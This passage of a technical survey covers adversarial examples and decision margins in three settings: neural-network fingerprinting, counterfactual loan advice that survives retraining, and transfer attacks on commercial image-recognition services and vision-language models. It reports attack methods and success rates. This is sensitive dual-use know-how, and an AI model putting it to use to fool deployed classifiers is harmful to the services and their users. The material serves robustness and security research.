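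(share of copies that match) × (1 − share of unrelated networks that match).

The owner trains 18 copies on the original's outputs and 18 unrelated networks on the true labels. A search then alters an image so that the copies, but not the unrelated networks, classify it as the target class. The owner keeps an image only if it scores at least 0.95 on these networks.

Lukas and colleagues also tested the search's output on networks the search had not used. With the change limited to ε = 0.01, copies matched 85% of the time and unrelated networks matched 42% of the time, for a score of 0.49. At ε = 0.15, copies matched 98% of the time, but unrelated networks matched 75% of the time, and the score fell to 0.24. Allowing larger changes increased general transfer, even though the search was designed to avoid it. Some of the false matches occurred because classes resemble each other. A network that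 misclassifies an altered image of a cat is likely to choose dog, whichever network the owner used to compute the alteration.

A fingerprint of 100 images can identify copies even when each image is unreliable. At ε = 0.025, the match rates of copies and unrelated networks differed by about 30 percentage points, and the AUC was 1.0. The fingerprint also survived fine-tuning and the removal of up to 80% of the weights. But when the thief used adversarial training to extract a copy, the match rate fell to 15%, below the 75% needed to identify it.

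The same search could help an attacker against the voting defence. The attacker would train many copies of the factory network and look for an image that fools all of them, whether or not it also fools unrelated networks. The 85% match rate shows that attacks chosen this way can fool copies the search did not use, although those copies were extracted rather than retrained from noisy weights.

### Characteristic examples

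Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, add random noise to the network's weights instead of using a set of trained copies. Their characteristic examples start as random pixels rather than a photograph. A search changes the pixels until the owner's network assigns the image a chosen class with almost complete confidence. At each step, the search also adds noise between −δ and δ to the weights, so the image has to keep its class when the weights change.

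To reduce general transfer, the method filters out the image's lowest frequencies, which are its broad, smooth patterns. Classifiers rely heavily on these patterns, so different networks are likely to respond to them similarly. The filter removes only about 0.4% of the frequency components.

The table shows results for 100 filtered images made on VGG-16, an ImageNet network. Wang and colleagues report the difference between the match rates of pruned copies and VGG-19, a related but separately trained network. The survival rates shown here are that difference plus VGG-19's rate.

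| Weight noise δ | Survival, 40% pruned | Survival, 80% pruned | False matches, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 29% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 56% | 24% |
| 0.003 | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| 0.007 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

A little weight noise is worth adding. Raising it from 0 to 0.001 increases survival by 20 to 27 percentage points and false matches by 8 points. By 0.007, the images survive every change tested, but VGG-19 matches 98% of them, so they no longer identify VGG-16. A large k has the same drawback, because an image that keeps its class under many changes to one network also tends to get that class from other networks.

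The filter improves this trade-off. Without it, images made with δ = 0.001 survived 40% pruning about as often (90%), but VGG-19 matched 60% of them, compared with 24% with the filter. Images that survive equally well on copies of a network can therefore differ in how well they transfer to unrelated ones. However, VGG-19 was the only unrelated network in this test, and its architecture is close to VGG-16's.

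### How far past the boundary?

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that a single image near the decision boundary captures only the part of the boundary around it, which extraction may move. They add a universal perturbation to images from many parts of the data and compare how the outputs of the original and suspect models change. They report identifying extracted copies with more than 99.99% confidence using 20 fingerprints.

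In March 2026, *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues) derived a minimum and a maximum for the distance past the boundary. Its method, AnaFP, finds the smallest change, of length d, that takes a training image across the boundary. It then multiplies that change by a stretch factor τ, so the overshoot is (τ − 1)d.

For the minimum, suppose a thief's modifications change each logit at the fingerprint image by at most e. The chosen class may lose e while its rival gains e, so the label survives if the original margin is above 2e. This is the simplest justification for κ. If the margin grows by g for each unit of distance near the boundary, the condition becomes approximately

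τ > 1 + 2e/(gd).

For the maximum, suppose an unrelated network gives the clean image its correct class with a margin of at least M, and its logits change by at most L per unit of distance. Over a distance of τd, the correct class can lose at most Lτd and a rival can gain at most that much. The network must therefore keep the correct class if

τ < M/(2Ld).

With d = 1, g = 10, e = 1, M = 15 and L = 5, τ has to lie between 1.2 and 1.5. If retraining can shift each logit by 3 instead of 1, the minimum becomes 1.6 and no value of τ satisfies both conditions.

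In practice, Yang and colleagues estimated e, M and L from six altered copies and six unrelated networks. When they used cautious estimates of M and L, no image satisfied both conditions. Using the median estimates instead produced 56 usable fingerprints and an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10, but without the guarantee. Loosening the conditions much further produced 1,158 fingerprints and lowered the AUC to 0.896. In their tests, choosing τ separately for each image also worked better than giving every image the same probability margin.

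The next table gives AUCs by type of modification for CIFAR-10 networks in the same study. It includes two methods from 2025. AKH uses images that the original network misclassifies without any attack, and GMFIP trains a second network to generate fingerprints. In this table, distillation is a form of model extraction, not a defence.

| Method | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Distillation |
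|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.756 |
| Universal perturbations | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.679 |
| AKH | 0.999 | 0.848 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| GMFIP | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.711 | 0.591 |
| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.616 | 0.559 |

All the methods recognised pruned copies but performed worst on distilled ones. At a threshold where AnaFP identified 80% of distilled copies, it also wrongly flagged 22% of unrelated networks as copies. IPGuard's score of 0.741 after fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' results, in which every fine-tuned copy matched the whole fingerprint. More aggressive fine-tuning or a poorly chosen k could explain the difference.

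The same four researchers took another approach in *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Moving an image deep into the target class helps it survive but makes it less unique, so they place it near the point where all the classes meet. Suppose a network with ten classes gives dog a probability of 40%. If cat has 35%, dog leads by only 0.13 logits. If the other nine classes share the remaining 60% equally, dog leads each by about 1.8 logits, a larger margin with the same confidence in dog.

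Geng and colleagues also group five such images into each fingerprint and keep the groups that best separate known copies from unrelated networks. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.893, compared with 0.675 for IPGuard. The grouping and selection make it hard to tell how much the placement contributed. The method still performed poorly against adversarial training on TinyImageNet, where the AUC was only 0.545.

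On distilled CIFAR-100 copies, IrisFP's AUC was 0.927 and AnaFP's was 0.596, but the scores come from different experiments. ADV-TRA, an older method tested in both, scored 0.899 in the IrisFP experiments and 0.561 in the AnaFP experiments, so the distilled copies in the IrisFP experiments were probably much easier to recognise.

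## Counterfactual explanations after retraining

Like the owner of a fingerprinted network, a person refused a loan may depend on an input keeping its label after someone else retrains the model. If the bank advises a higher income, the applicant may need a year to earn it, and by then the bank may have retrained its model. Researchers who study this kind of advice directly measure how often it still works after retraining, and they have examined whether confidence is enough to protect it.

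### The smallest change that wins approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by describing a change that would have reversed it. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and says it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. Ideally, such a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the applicant's details that would have reversed the decision.

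Finding one is mathematically the same problem as a minimum-distance attack. Wachter's method minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ × d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's logit for approval, s is a target score, d is the distance from the original application and λ sets the weight given to distance. A target of s = 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of approval. With two classes, s is the confidence margin, so it does the job of κ. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that when the model is locally linear, this method and the Carlini–Wagner attack find the same point for certain settings. With s = 0, so does DeepFool.

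Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples have different purposes. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label and by how far the altered input may be from the original. The model must misclassify an adversarial example, but its new prediction for a counterfactual may be correct, since an applicant who earns £15,000 more may really be a better risk. The applicant can also accept a larger change if it is practical, because the change doesn't have to go unnoticed. The data are usually tables of incomes, debts and payment records, and a useful explanation can't depend on the applicant becoming younger. Many methods also require the altered application to resemble real ones.

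### One missing training example

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested two very small changes in training on six tabular data sets. For each data set, they trained a network, computed counterfactuals on it, and then trained 200 more networks from scratch. Half of these had new random starting weights, and the other half kept the original starting weights but were trained without one example.

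One baseline was the EAD attack with its confidence setting at 0.5. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, retraining without one of the 7,844 training examples invalidated 55% of the counterfactuals that this attack found under the L2 norm. Retraining from a new random start invalidated 61%.

Black and colleagues found that moving further from the original input is an unreliable way to make counterfactuals survive retraining in deep networks, although earlier work on simpler models had recommended it. On HELOC, the size of a change explained 17% of the variation in how often it failed, and on the other data sets it explained at most 6%. On a Taiwanese credit data set, changes from the EAD attack had an average L2 size of 2.65 and failed 72% of the time when models were retrained from new random starts. PGD's changes averaged 0.75 and failed 24% of the time. PGD maximizes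 confidence, so it may have gone further past the decision boundary despite making smaller changes.

They also prove that moving away from one boundary can bring a point closer to another. Suppose two boundaries run along the axes of a graph and an application sits at (1, 1). Moving it to (1.1, 0) takes it further from the vertical boundary but puts it on the horizontal one. This cannot happen with a linear model, which has only one boundary.

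Overshooting may still work despite the weak correlation, because the size of a change is d + m, where d is the distance to the boundary and m is the overshoot, and d varies between applicants. An applicant far from approval needs a large change just to reach the boundary, and that change is as fragile as any other that stops there.

### A plateau and a peak

Confidence can also mislead. Suppose a model gives anyone earning less than £34,000 a 10% probability of approval. The probability climbs to 90% at £35,000, perhaps because of one odd training example, and falls back to 10% at £36,000. It then rises by 10 percentage points for each extra £1,000 until it reaches 90% at £44,000, and stays there.

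An applicant earning £30,000 who wants the smallest change that gives 90% confidence, a margin of 2.2 logits, will be told to earn £35,000. An income of £46,000 gives the same confidence but lies on a plateau in the curve of confidence against income. Retraining could move the whole curve £1,000 to the right.

| Income | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| £35,000 (peak) | 90% | 10% |
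| £46,000 (plateau) | 90% | 90% |

The Lipschitz constant K is the most that the output can change per unit of distance in a given region, so a sideways shift of size h lowers the probability by at most K × h. On the peak, K is 80 points per £1,000, so the 40-point lead over the 50% threshold is enough for a shift of only £500. Around the plateau, K is at most 10 points per £1,000, so the same lead is enough for a shift of at least £4,000.

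If retraining instead lowered the whole curve by 30 percentage points, both incomes would still have a 60% probability and be approved. A margin protects the two incomes equally against a drop in the score, but it protects one much more than the other against a shift in the boundary.

### Stable Neighbor Search

Black and colleagues give a theoretical reason to consider both confidence and smoothness. Their theorem limits how much the average gradient around a point, which indicates the way a nearby boundary faces, can change when only the network's last layer changes. The limit is the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers multiplied by the sum of two terms. One term contains p(1 − p), where p is the network's probability for the desired class, and this product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The other term does not depend on confidence. Making the earlier layers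 smoother lowers their Lipschitz constant and so shrinks the whole limit, whereas raising confidence tends to shrink only the first term. The theorem does not predict how many counterfactuals will fail.

Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from a counterfactual that another method has found. It then looks within a fixed distance for a point x′ with a high probability and a low Lipschitz constant, which means maximising

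p(x′) − K.

Since K is expensive to optimise, they simplify the objective in stages:

1. They measure K only along the straight line from the all-zero input to x′, as the steepest gradient on that line.
2. They replace that gradient with the rate at which p changes along the line, which is never larger apart from a constant factor.
3. They reason that the curve of p along the line will be flatter if the area under it is larger, so they maximise the area instead.

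A high probability at x′ already increases the area, so the first term is no longer necessary. This leaves the average of p(t × x′) as t runs from 0 to 1. The method approximates this average with ten points and improves x′ over 200 steps.

In the income example, the average probability is 11% between £0 and £35,000 and 22% between £0 and £46,000. The search would therefore prefer the plateau if it were within the permitted distance. But the third simplification is imprecise, because a curve that jumps to 100% near the start has both a large area and a steep slope. The line from zero may also have little to do with the region around the counterfactual. In the German Credit data, which Black and colleagues standardised, zero represents an average applicant, but in HELOC it represents the lowest value of every feature.

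Even so, the method worked well. The table shows failure rates for counterfactuals from the L2 version of the EAD attack before and after applying Stable Neighbor Search.

| Data set | One example removed | New random start | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% → 0% | 56% → 6% | 4.49 → 6.23 |
| HELOC | 55% → 0% | 61% → 0% | 0.11 → 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | 27% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 2.65 → 4.68 |
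| Seizure (brain recordings) | 64% → 2% | 77% → 13% | 8.23 → 9.60 |

On HELOC, the change became more than fifteen times as large, so added distance could explain much of the improvement. German Credit is better evidence that the choice of point matters. An older method that looks for realistic applications made larger changes, 7.15 on average, and 35% of its counterfactuals failed after retraining from new random starts. However, it found counterfactuals for only 38% of applicants, so the two averages cover different people.

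### A guarantee and its assumptions

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, sample the surroundings of a counterfactual directly. They draw k random neighbours x₁, …, x_k from a bell curve centred on it, with standard deviation σ for each feature. Its stability R is the average of

m(x_i) − γ × ‖x − x_i‖,

where m is the original model's probability of approval and γ is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constants of the original and all retrained models. If M is a retrained model and γ_m is the original's own Lipschitz constant, they prove that M(x) is at least R − ε with probability at least

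1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ_m + γ)²σ²)).

A counterfactual with R − ε of at least 0.5 therefore survives retraining with at least that probability. If k = 1,000, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and both constants are 0.5, the chance of failure is below one in a trillion.

That figure depends on strong assumptions about retraining. At every point, the retrained models' average output must equal the original model's output, and their outputs must vary little where real data lie. The theorem also requires ε to be more than twice the largest change any retrained model makes to the average output around the counterfactual. With ε = 0.05, each retrained model must change that local average by less than 2.5 percentage points, however many neighbours are drawn. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) criticises the limit on variance because it excludes some equally good models whose predictions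 vary widely.

The smoothness penalty is also severe. HELOC has 40 features after processing, so with σ = 0.1 a random neighbour is typically about 0.63 away. If γ is 1, R cannot exceed about 0.37, even when the model gives every neighbour a 100% probability.

No guarantee that a counterfactual stays valid can cover every change to the model. Hamman and colleagues prove that for any counterfactual, there can be a model that behaves like the original almost everywhere but rejects that one point. Adversarial training on old attacks is a targeted change of this kind.

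In practice, γ is often unknown, so they replace the penalty with |m(x) − m(x_i)|, which loses the guarantee. If each of the two incomes has three neighbours, offset by −£500, £0 and +£500, the income on the peak has an average probability of 0.63 and an average difference of 0.27, so its score is about 0.37. The income on the plateau scores 0.90.

Their algorithm, T-Rex:I, moves an ordinary counterfactual in a direction that raises this score until the score passes a threshold. The next table gives the share of counterfactuals that survived in 50 networks trained from new random starts, with the average L2 change in brackets. The CTG dataset contains fetal heart recordings, and Adult contains census records.

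| Data set | Smallest change | T-Rex:I | Stable Neighbor Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 13.5% (0.11) | 98.5% (0.29) | 97.9% (0.31) |
| German Credit | 26.6% (0.48) | 99.2% (1.20) | 99.9% (1.44) |
| CTG | 19.7% (0.08) | 100% (0.42) | 100% (1.07) |
| Taiwanese credit | 21.1% (2.84) | 96.8% (3.06) | 96.7% (3.10) |
| Adult | 50.0% (0.18) | 98.2% (0.24) | 97.9% (0.37) |

On the Taiwanese data, T-Rex:I raised survival from 21.1% to 96.8% while lengthening the average change by only 8%. Most of the original change had gone into reaching the boundary, so a small addition greatly increased the distance past it.

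### Is a confidence threshold enough?

The practical stability score cannot exceed m(x), the model's confidence at the counterfactual, because a neighbour with a higher probability contributes m(x) to the average and one with a lower probability contributes less. A stability threshold of 0.8 is therefore at least as strict as a confidence threshold of 0.8, and comparing the two at the same threshold favours stability. A fairer comparison holds the size of the change to the input fixed.

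Hamman and colleagues published the figures for German Credit, though they did not compare them this way.

| Requirement | Average L2 change | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.5 | 0.54 | 32.6% |
| Confidence at least 0.8 | 0.68 | 61.0% |
| Stability at least 0.6 | 0.68 | 61.7% |
| Confidence at least 0.9 | 0.76 | 71.0% |
| Stability at least 0.7 | 0.76 | 67.0% |
| Stability at least 0.9 | 0.91 | 89.0% |

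For the same size of change, plain confidence did about as well as stability. With size measured as the sum of the absolute changes, confidence did better. A confidence threshold of 0.9 gave 79.5% survival at a size of 2.24, while a stability threshold of 0.6 gave 72.9% at 2.40. These results come from one data set, and the confidence thresholds stop at 0.9 (a margin of 2.2 logits), so they don't show whether a higher threshold would have matched the 89% survival. Still, sharp peaks seem to have been too rare here to give the stability test a clear advantage.

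Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, let the user choose a target confidence, such as a probability of 80%, and search for the smallest change that reaches it. They argue that a higher target makes the result robust by construction because it lies deeper inside the desired class. The income peak is a counterexample to this argument. Their experiments also focus more on errors in carrying out the advice than on retraining.

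### Eight kinds of model change

Most methods have been tested only on the model changes that their designers chose. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods and two simple baselines on the same changed networks. They made 200 variants of each original network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, including new random starts, resampled data, wrong labels, different architectures and small random changes to the weights.

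The table shows average survival across all eight kinds for two of the four data sets. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to that feature's normal spread.

| Method | Breast cancer: survival | Distance | HELOC: survival | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8% | 1.157 | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.689 | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest approved example | 94.8% | 1.554 | 83.1% | 0.858 |
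| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.860 | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% | 1.917 | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 2.616 | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Retraining from new random starts changed only 4.6% of ordinary test predictions on average across the data sets, but on the breast-cancer data it invalidated half of Wachter's counterfactuals. Points just past a boundary are far more likely than ordinary inputs to change class after retraining, as expected from the argument about the nearest crossing.

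RobX was the most reliable method: at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived each kind of change on every data set. Like Hamman and colleagues' test, it samples points near a candidate and gives a higher score when their average probability is high and varies little. If a candidate fails, RobX moves it towards an approved training example that passes. BetaRCE, introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), instead trains a set of alternative networks and uses them to estimate how many other networks would accept the candidate. The search for conferrable examples also used trained copies.

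*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that exactly computing robustness to limited weight changes is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for large networks. Its method, APΔS, therefore tests random weight changes and gives a probabilistic guarantee. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of the APΔS counterfactuals survived small weight changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random initialization. The guarantee covered only changes of up to about 0.008 in each weight, whereas independently trained networks differed by 0.62 or more in at least one weight. When Kostrzewa and Zięba raised the limit to that level in a small trial, the method found no counterfactuals.

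On HELOC, the allowance was about six times as large, which may explain why APΔS did so much better there. APΔS's counterfactuals were also closer to the original applications than Wachter's, so the larger changes were again less reliable. The benchmark did not include a plain confidence threshold, so it cannot show how much of RobX's advantage comes from testing the neighbours.

### Who pays for the margin

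Ganesh and colleagues ran 7,020 experiments on 39 data sets and found that counterfactual advice generally survived retraining more often in regions where approved examples most outweighed refused ones in the training data. Attackers can make less use of such regions, because altering a photograph of a cat enough to place it among photographs of dogs may make it look like a dog. Survival rates for counterfactuals may therefore overstate how often adversarial examples survive.

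For applicants, these regions mostly reflect the majority group. Stricter requirements widened the differences between groups in how much applicants had to change, sometimes after the share of advice that survived retraining had stopped improving. Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender train several equally good models and deploy the one under which the most advice still works. If one applicant's advice works under a random model with probability p, the chance that it works under at least one of k independently drawn models is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 99.9% for p = 0.5 and k = 10. But the lender has to use one model for everybody, and in their experiments some advice could fail even under the best candidate.

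## Commercial image-recognition services: margin or size of the change?

Someone attacking a commercial image-recognition service cannot inspect its network or training data, but they can compute an attack on a local network, send the altered image to the service and read the labels that come back. This tests whether a larger margin helps attacks transfer. In the largest test of this kind, raising the margin, κ, did not reliably help, and the results suggest that the total size of the change matters more.

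### Raising κ against four services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service). To test recognition of everyday objects, they altered each of 200 photographs using 180 combinations of local network, training method and attack algorithm, producing 36,000 images.

A service usually returns several labels with confidence scores, and a broad label such as "sports" can be correct for a baseball. Mao and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if no acceptable label scored above a threshold (50% for Google and AWS, 10% for Baidu and Aliyun). Attacks computed on ResNet networks succeeded on average 23% of the time against Google, 19% against Baidu, 7% against AWS and 6% against Aliyun. These rates include any photographs that the service would have mislabeled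 without an attack.

The study measured each altered image's margin on its source network, sorted the margins into five levels and compared success rates. Only Baidu was clearly easier to fool at higher levels. Across the services, the relationship between margin and success rate had a p-value of 0.303, so a slope at least this large would appear about 30% of the time if the margin made no difference.

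Mao and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack at increasing values of κ on four local networks and sent the resulting images to AWS and Baidu. A higher κ did not always help. With one network, raising it from 60 to 200 brought no improvement against AWS. They concluded that the raw logit gap is neither a good measure of transferability nor a good tool for increasing it.

The κ test is weakened because the rates at 60 and 200 come from different sets of photographs. The search had a fixed number of steps and found fewer adversarial examples as κ rose, and those it still found at 200 came from photographs on which the source's margin was easiest to raise. The AWS example also doesn't cover raising κ from 0 to 60, and in the digit experiments most of the improvement came below 40.

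Mao and colleagues set κ to 0 throughout their main comparison of attack algorithms, so the Carlini–Wagner attack stopped at the boundary. In that setting, it succeeded about 12 percentage points less often than FGSM, but they acknowledge that a real attacker might prefer a large κ.

### A slight improvement across 18 networks

In an earlier study, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet networks and tried each network's adversarial examples on the other 17. Raising κ made Carlini–Wagner attacks transfer slightly better and also improved the transfer of EAD attacks, but both still transferred less well than I-FGSM attacks.

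As in the digit tests at very high κ, failed searches may hide part of the benefit, because Su and colleagues divided successful transfers by all attempted attacks. Suppose every search succeeds at κ = 0 and 10% of the results transfer, while at a higher κ only a quarter of the searches succeed but 40% of those results transfer. If the failed searches fool no other network, the reported rate is 10% in both cases.

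Searches often failed at high κ. On one small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, the attacks almost never reached a margin of 40, even though this network was among the easiest to fool. Su and colleagues explain that the range of logits differs between networks, so a fixed margin is harder to reach on some than on others.

### What κ = 20 means in two networks

Suppose network B is a copy of network A with all the weights and biases in its last layer multiplied by ten. Both networks have the same decision boundary, but every margin is ten times as large on B.

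Suppose an attack moves an image past this boundary, and the margin grows by 2 logits per unit of distance on A and by 20 on B. The victim's boundary lies 3 units beyond this one. There are only two classes, and the probability gap in the table is the probability of the wrong class minus that of the correct one.

| Distance past the source's boundary | Margin on A | Probability gap on A | Margin on B | Probability gap on B | Fools the victim? |
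|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 | 10 | 0.9999 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 20 | 1.0000 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 0.9993 | 80 | 1.0000 | Yes |
| 10 | 20 | 1.0000 | 200 | 1.0000 | Yes |

An attack with κ = 20 moves the image 10 units past the boundary on A, which is enough to fool the victim, but only 1 unit past it on B, which is not. Within either network, a larger margin always means a better chance of transfer. Pooling attacks from both networks breaks this pattern, because a margin of 8 on A succeeds while a margin of 20 on B fails.

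Mao and colleagues pooled margins in this way, from source networks with different architectures and training. Differences in logit scale could therefore have hidden a real effect and contributed to the p-value of 0.303. But they cannot explain why raising κ on a single network sometimes failed to help, because that network's logit scale stayed the same.

An attacker can correct for scale by comparing κ with the source's usual margin on unaltered images. If that margin is 8 on A and 80 on B, a κ of 20 is 2.5 times the usual margin on A and a quarter on B. The correction is exact when one network is a scaled copy of the other, but less reliable when their margins grow at different rates as the image moves past the boundary.

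### Margins measured in probabilities

Mao and colleagues repeated their analysis with the gap between the two highest probabilities. Success rose with this gap on all the services (p = 0.002). They recommend that anyone testing a service use attacks with a large probability gap.

The two p-values make the difference between the measures look clearer than it is. The estimated slope was 0.010 per level for the probability gap (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.014) and 0.005 for the raw gap (−0.005 to 0.015). The second interval contains the first, so the raw gap might be just as strongly related to success.

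The probability gap also depends on scale. For an image half a unit past the boundary, the gap is 0.46 on A and 0.9999 on B, although the two networks make identical predictions. Rescaling has little effect only when the gap is already close to 1, where the gap can no longer separate strong attacks from weak ones. On B, the image 1 unit past the boundary fails and the image 10 units past it succeeds, but the gap rounds to 1.0000 for both.

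Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Logit Margin Matters* that this saturation starts at a lead of about 6 logits. Below that, the probability gap can still distinguish a narrow error from a confident one.

This may be enough to explain its success in the cloud study. Several of the algorithms make very small changes to the image and stop just past the boundary, where the probability gap is usually small. The gap may partly have distinguished these attacks from those that made larger changes.

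### Total size as a rival explanation

In the cloud study, the L2 norm of the change correlated strongly with the misclassification rate, with a coefficient above 0.8. The coefficient for the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value, was at most 0.41. That correlation came almost entirely from the L-infinity norm's overlap with the L2 norm, and the remaining correlation was slightly negative.

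The two norms can differ greatly. A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one value by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 0.1, while changing all of them by 0.1 gives about 89. The L-infinity norm is 0.1 in both cases.

Size is a serious confound because raising κ usually enlarges the change. Near-certain transfer between digit classifiers required a change about two and a half times the minimum, and in one image-forensics test the change grew 22-fold. The larger change, rather than the margin, could have caused the extra transfer in those experiments.

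The two explanations are equivalent for linear models. To tell them apart in other models, an experiment needs to vary the margin while keeping the size of the change fixed, or vice versa.

A correlation across attack algorithms doesn't show whether the margin or the size of the change helps an attack transfer. FGSM changes almost every colour value by the maximum amount, while the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0 looks for the smallest change. FGSM also takes only one step, in a direction computed from the original photograph, and this may help it transfer for reasons unrelated to size. Mao and colleagues warn that their regressions show correlations, not causes.

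The size of the change might matter especially for commercial services because they process images in ways that outsiders cannot see. Su and colleagues found that resizing an adversarial image can greatly reduce transfer. A service that resizes or compresses uploads could remove a small alteration before the image reaches its network, however large the margin was on the source model.

When the local network had misclassified a photograph before the attack, the altered version fooled the services at least as often as other altered photographs did. Such photographs probably also lie close to the services' decision boundaries, so a change of a given size moves them further past those boundaries.

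### Random noise that fooled Google

Mao and colleagues also tested the effect of the size of the change without using gradients. They randomly added 0.1 to, or subtracted it from, every colour value in a photograph, a change of about 25 grey levels. They drew new noise until the local network made a mistake, giving up after 1,000 attempts. The table compares the noisy photographs with the average attack computed on a ResNet.

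| Service | Random noise | Average attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | 23.2% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | 19.3% |
| Aliyun | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| AWS | 16.5% | 7.1% |

A large change can therefore mislead a commercial service even when nobody has computed which direction to move the image. But the experiment doesn't rule out a role for the margin, because Mao and colleagues kept only noise that fooled the local network and did not report how the discarded noise performed. Selecting noise this way would have contributed nothing if the discarded noise also misled Google 39% of the time, but would have accounted for most of the successes if the discarded noise did so only 10% of the time.

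An older experiment shows that noise can fool an image-recognition service without any local network. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, set randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, increasing the number until the service returned completely different labels. For 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% of the values on average, and replacing 35% always worked. At 14.25%, the typical change is roughly 50 grey levels, about twice that of Mao and colleagues' noise. The service may also have improved between the two tests.

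The noise result also does not show that size alone is sufficient. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment on halves of MNIST, enlarged adversarial changes fooled the second network far more often than random noise of the same size. The noise that fooled Google's service was also strong enough to leave noticeable patterns.

### Later attacks on deployed services

Later attacks have succeeded much more often. *StyLess* (2023) compares two methods on 1,000 photographs sent to Google Cloud Vision and reports success rates of 75.6% and 85.2%. It counts an attack as successful if the service's original top label is displaced, whereas Mao and colleagues required every acceptable label to fall below a threshold. The higher rates therefore do not necessarily mean that Google's service had become easier to fool.

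Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, tried the harder task of making services return a chosen wrong label. Their attack rescales the image in various ways during the search so that the change works at several sizes. Across Google, Microsoft Azure and Baidu, it succeeded 69.6% of the time when they computed it on one network and 91.7% when they used several. Unaltered photographs never produced the chosen labels on Baidu, the only service they checked for this. The attacks computed on several networks also made four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, pick the wrong label from six options 83.8% of the time.

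These results show that transferred attacks are a practical threat, but they do not isolate the effect of the margin. Weng and colleagues' test on Google Cloud Vision comes closer. They compared three ways to keep the target logit rising during the search. The one that rescales the logits at every step by the current gap between the top two did worst, with 12% targeted success compared with 15% and 16% for the others. The test used only 100 photographs, so these differences of three or four photographs could easily be chance. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also used a small sample, 60 photographs, to test attacks on Baidu's service. It reports a lead of at least 5 percentage points over rival methods, which can mean as few as three photographs.

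### Separating confidence from size

The clearest evidence that the size of the change itself matters comes from local networks. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, computed seven kinds of attack on four ImageNet networks and tested them on nine others. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 16 grey levels. They stopped every attack when the source network's loss reached the same value, so the source network was about equally wrong each time.

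They then added a term to the attack's objective that favoured a larger L2 change, and again stopped at the same loss. Transfer rose for every attack and every source. Greater confidence is unlikely to explain the rise, because the source's loss had not changed, although equal losses do not guarantee equal logit margins.

In another test, Chen, Tao and colleagues gave all the attacks a typical change of 15 grey levels, and almost all of them then transferred about equally well. But the limit was 16, so nearly every value had moved almost as far as it could, and the attacks could differ in little except which values they raised and which they lowered. PGD normally makes a typical change of only about 7 grey levels under this limit, which leaves attacks much more room to differ.

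Liu and colleagues' results show how large those differences can be. In their comparison of targeted attacks on 15 local networks, several methods had almost the same average L2 norm, about 23.5, but their average transfer rates ranged from 26.8% to 77.7%. Size cannot explain this range, so the direction of the change must matter a great deal. The comparison does not show whether the more successful attacks also had larger margins.

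*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports little correlation between transfer and the L2 norm of the change. However, different attacks on the same source model made changes of similar size in that evaluation, so it could have missed a strong effect of size.

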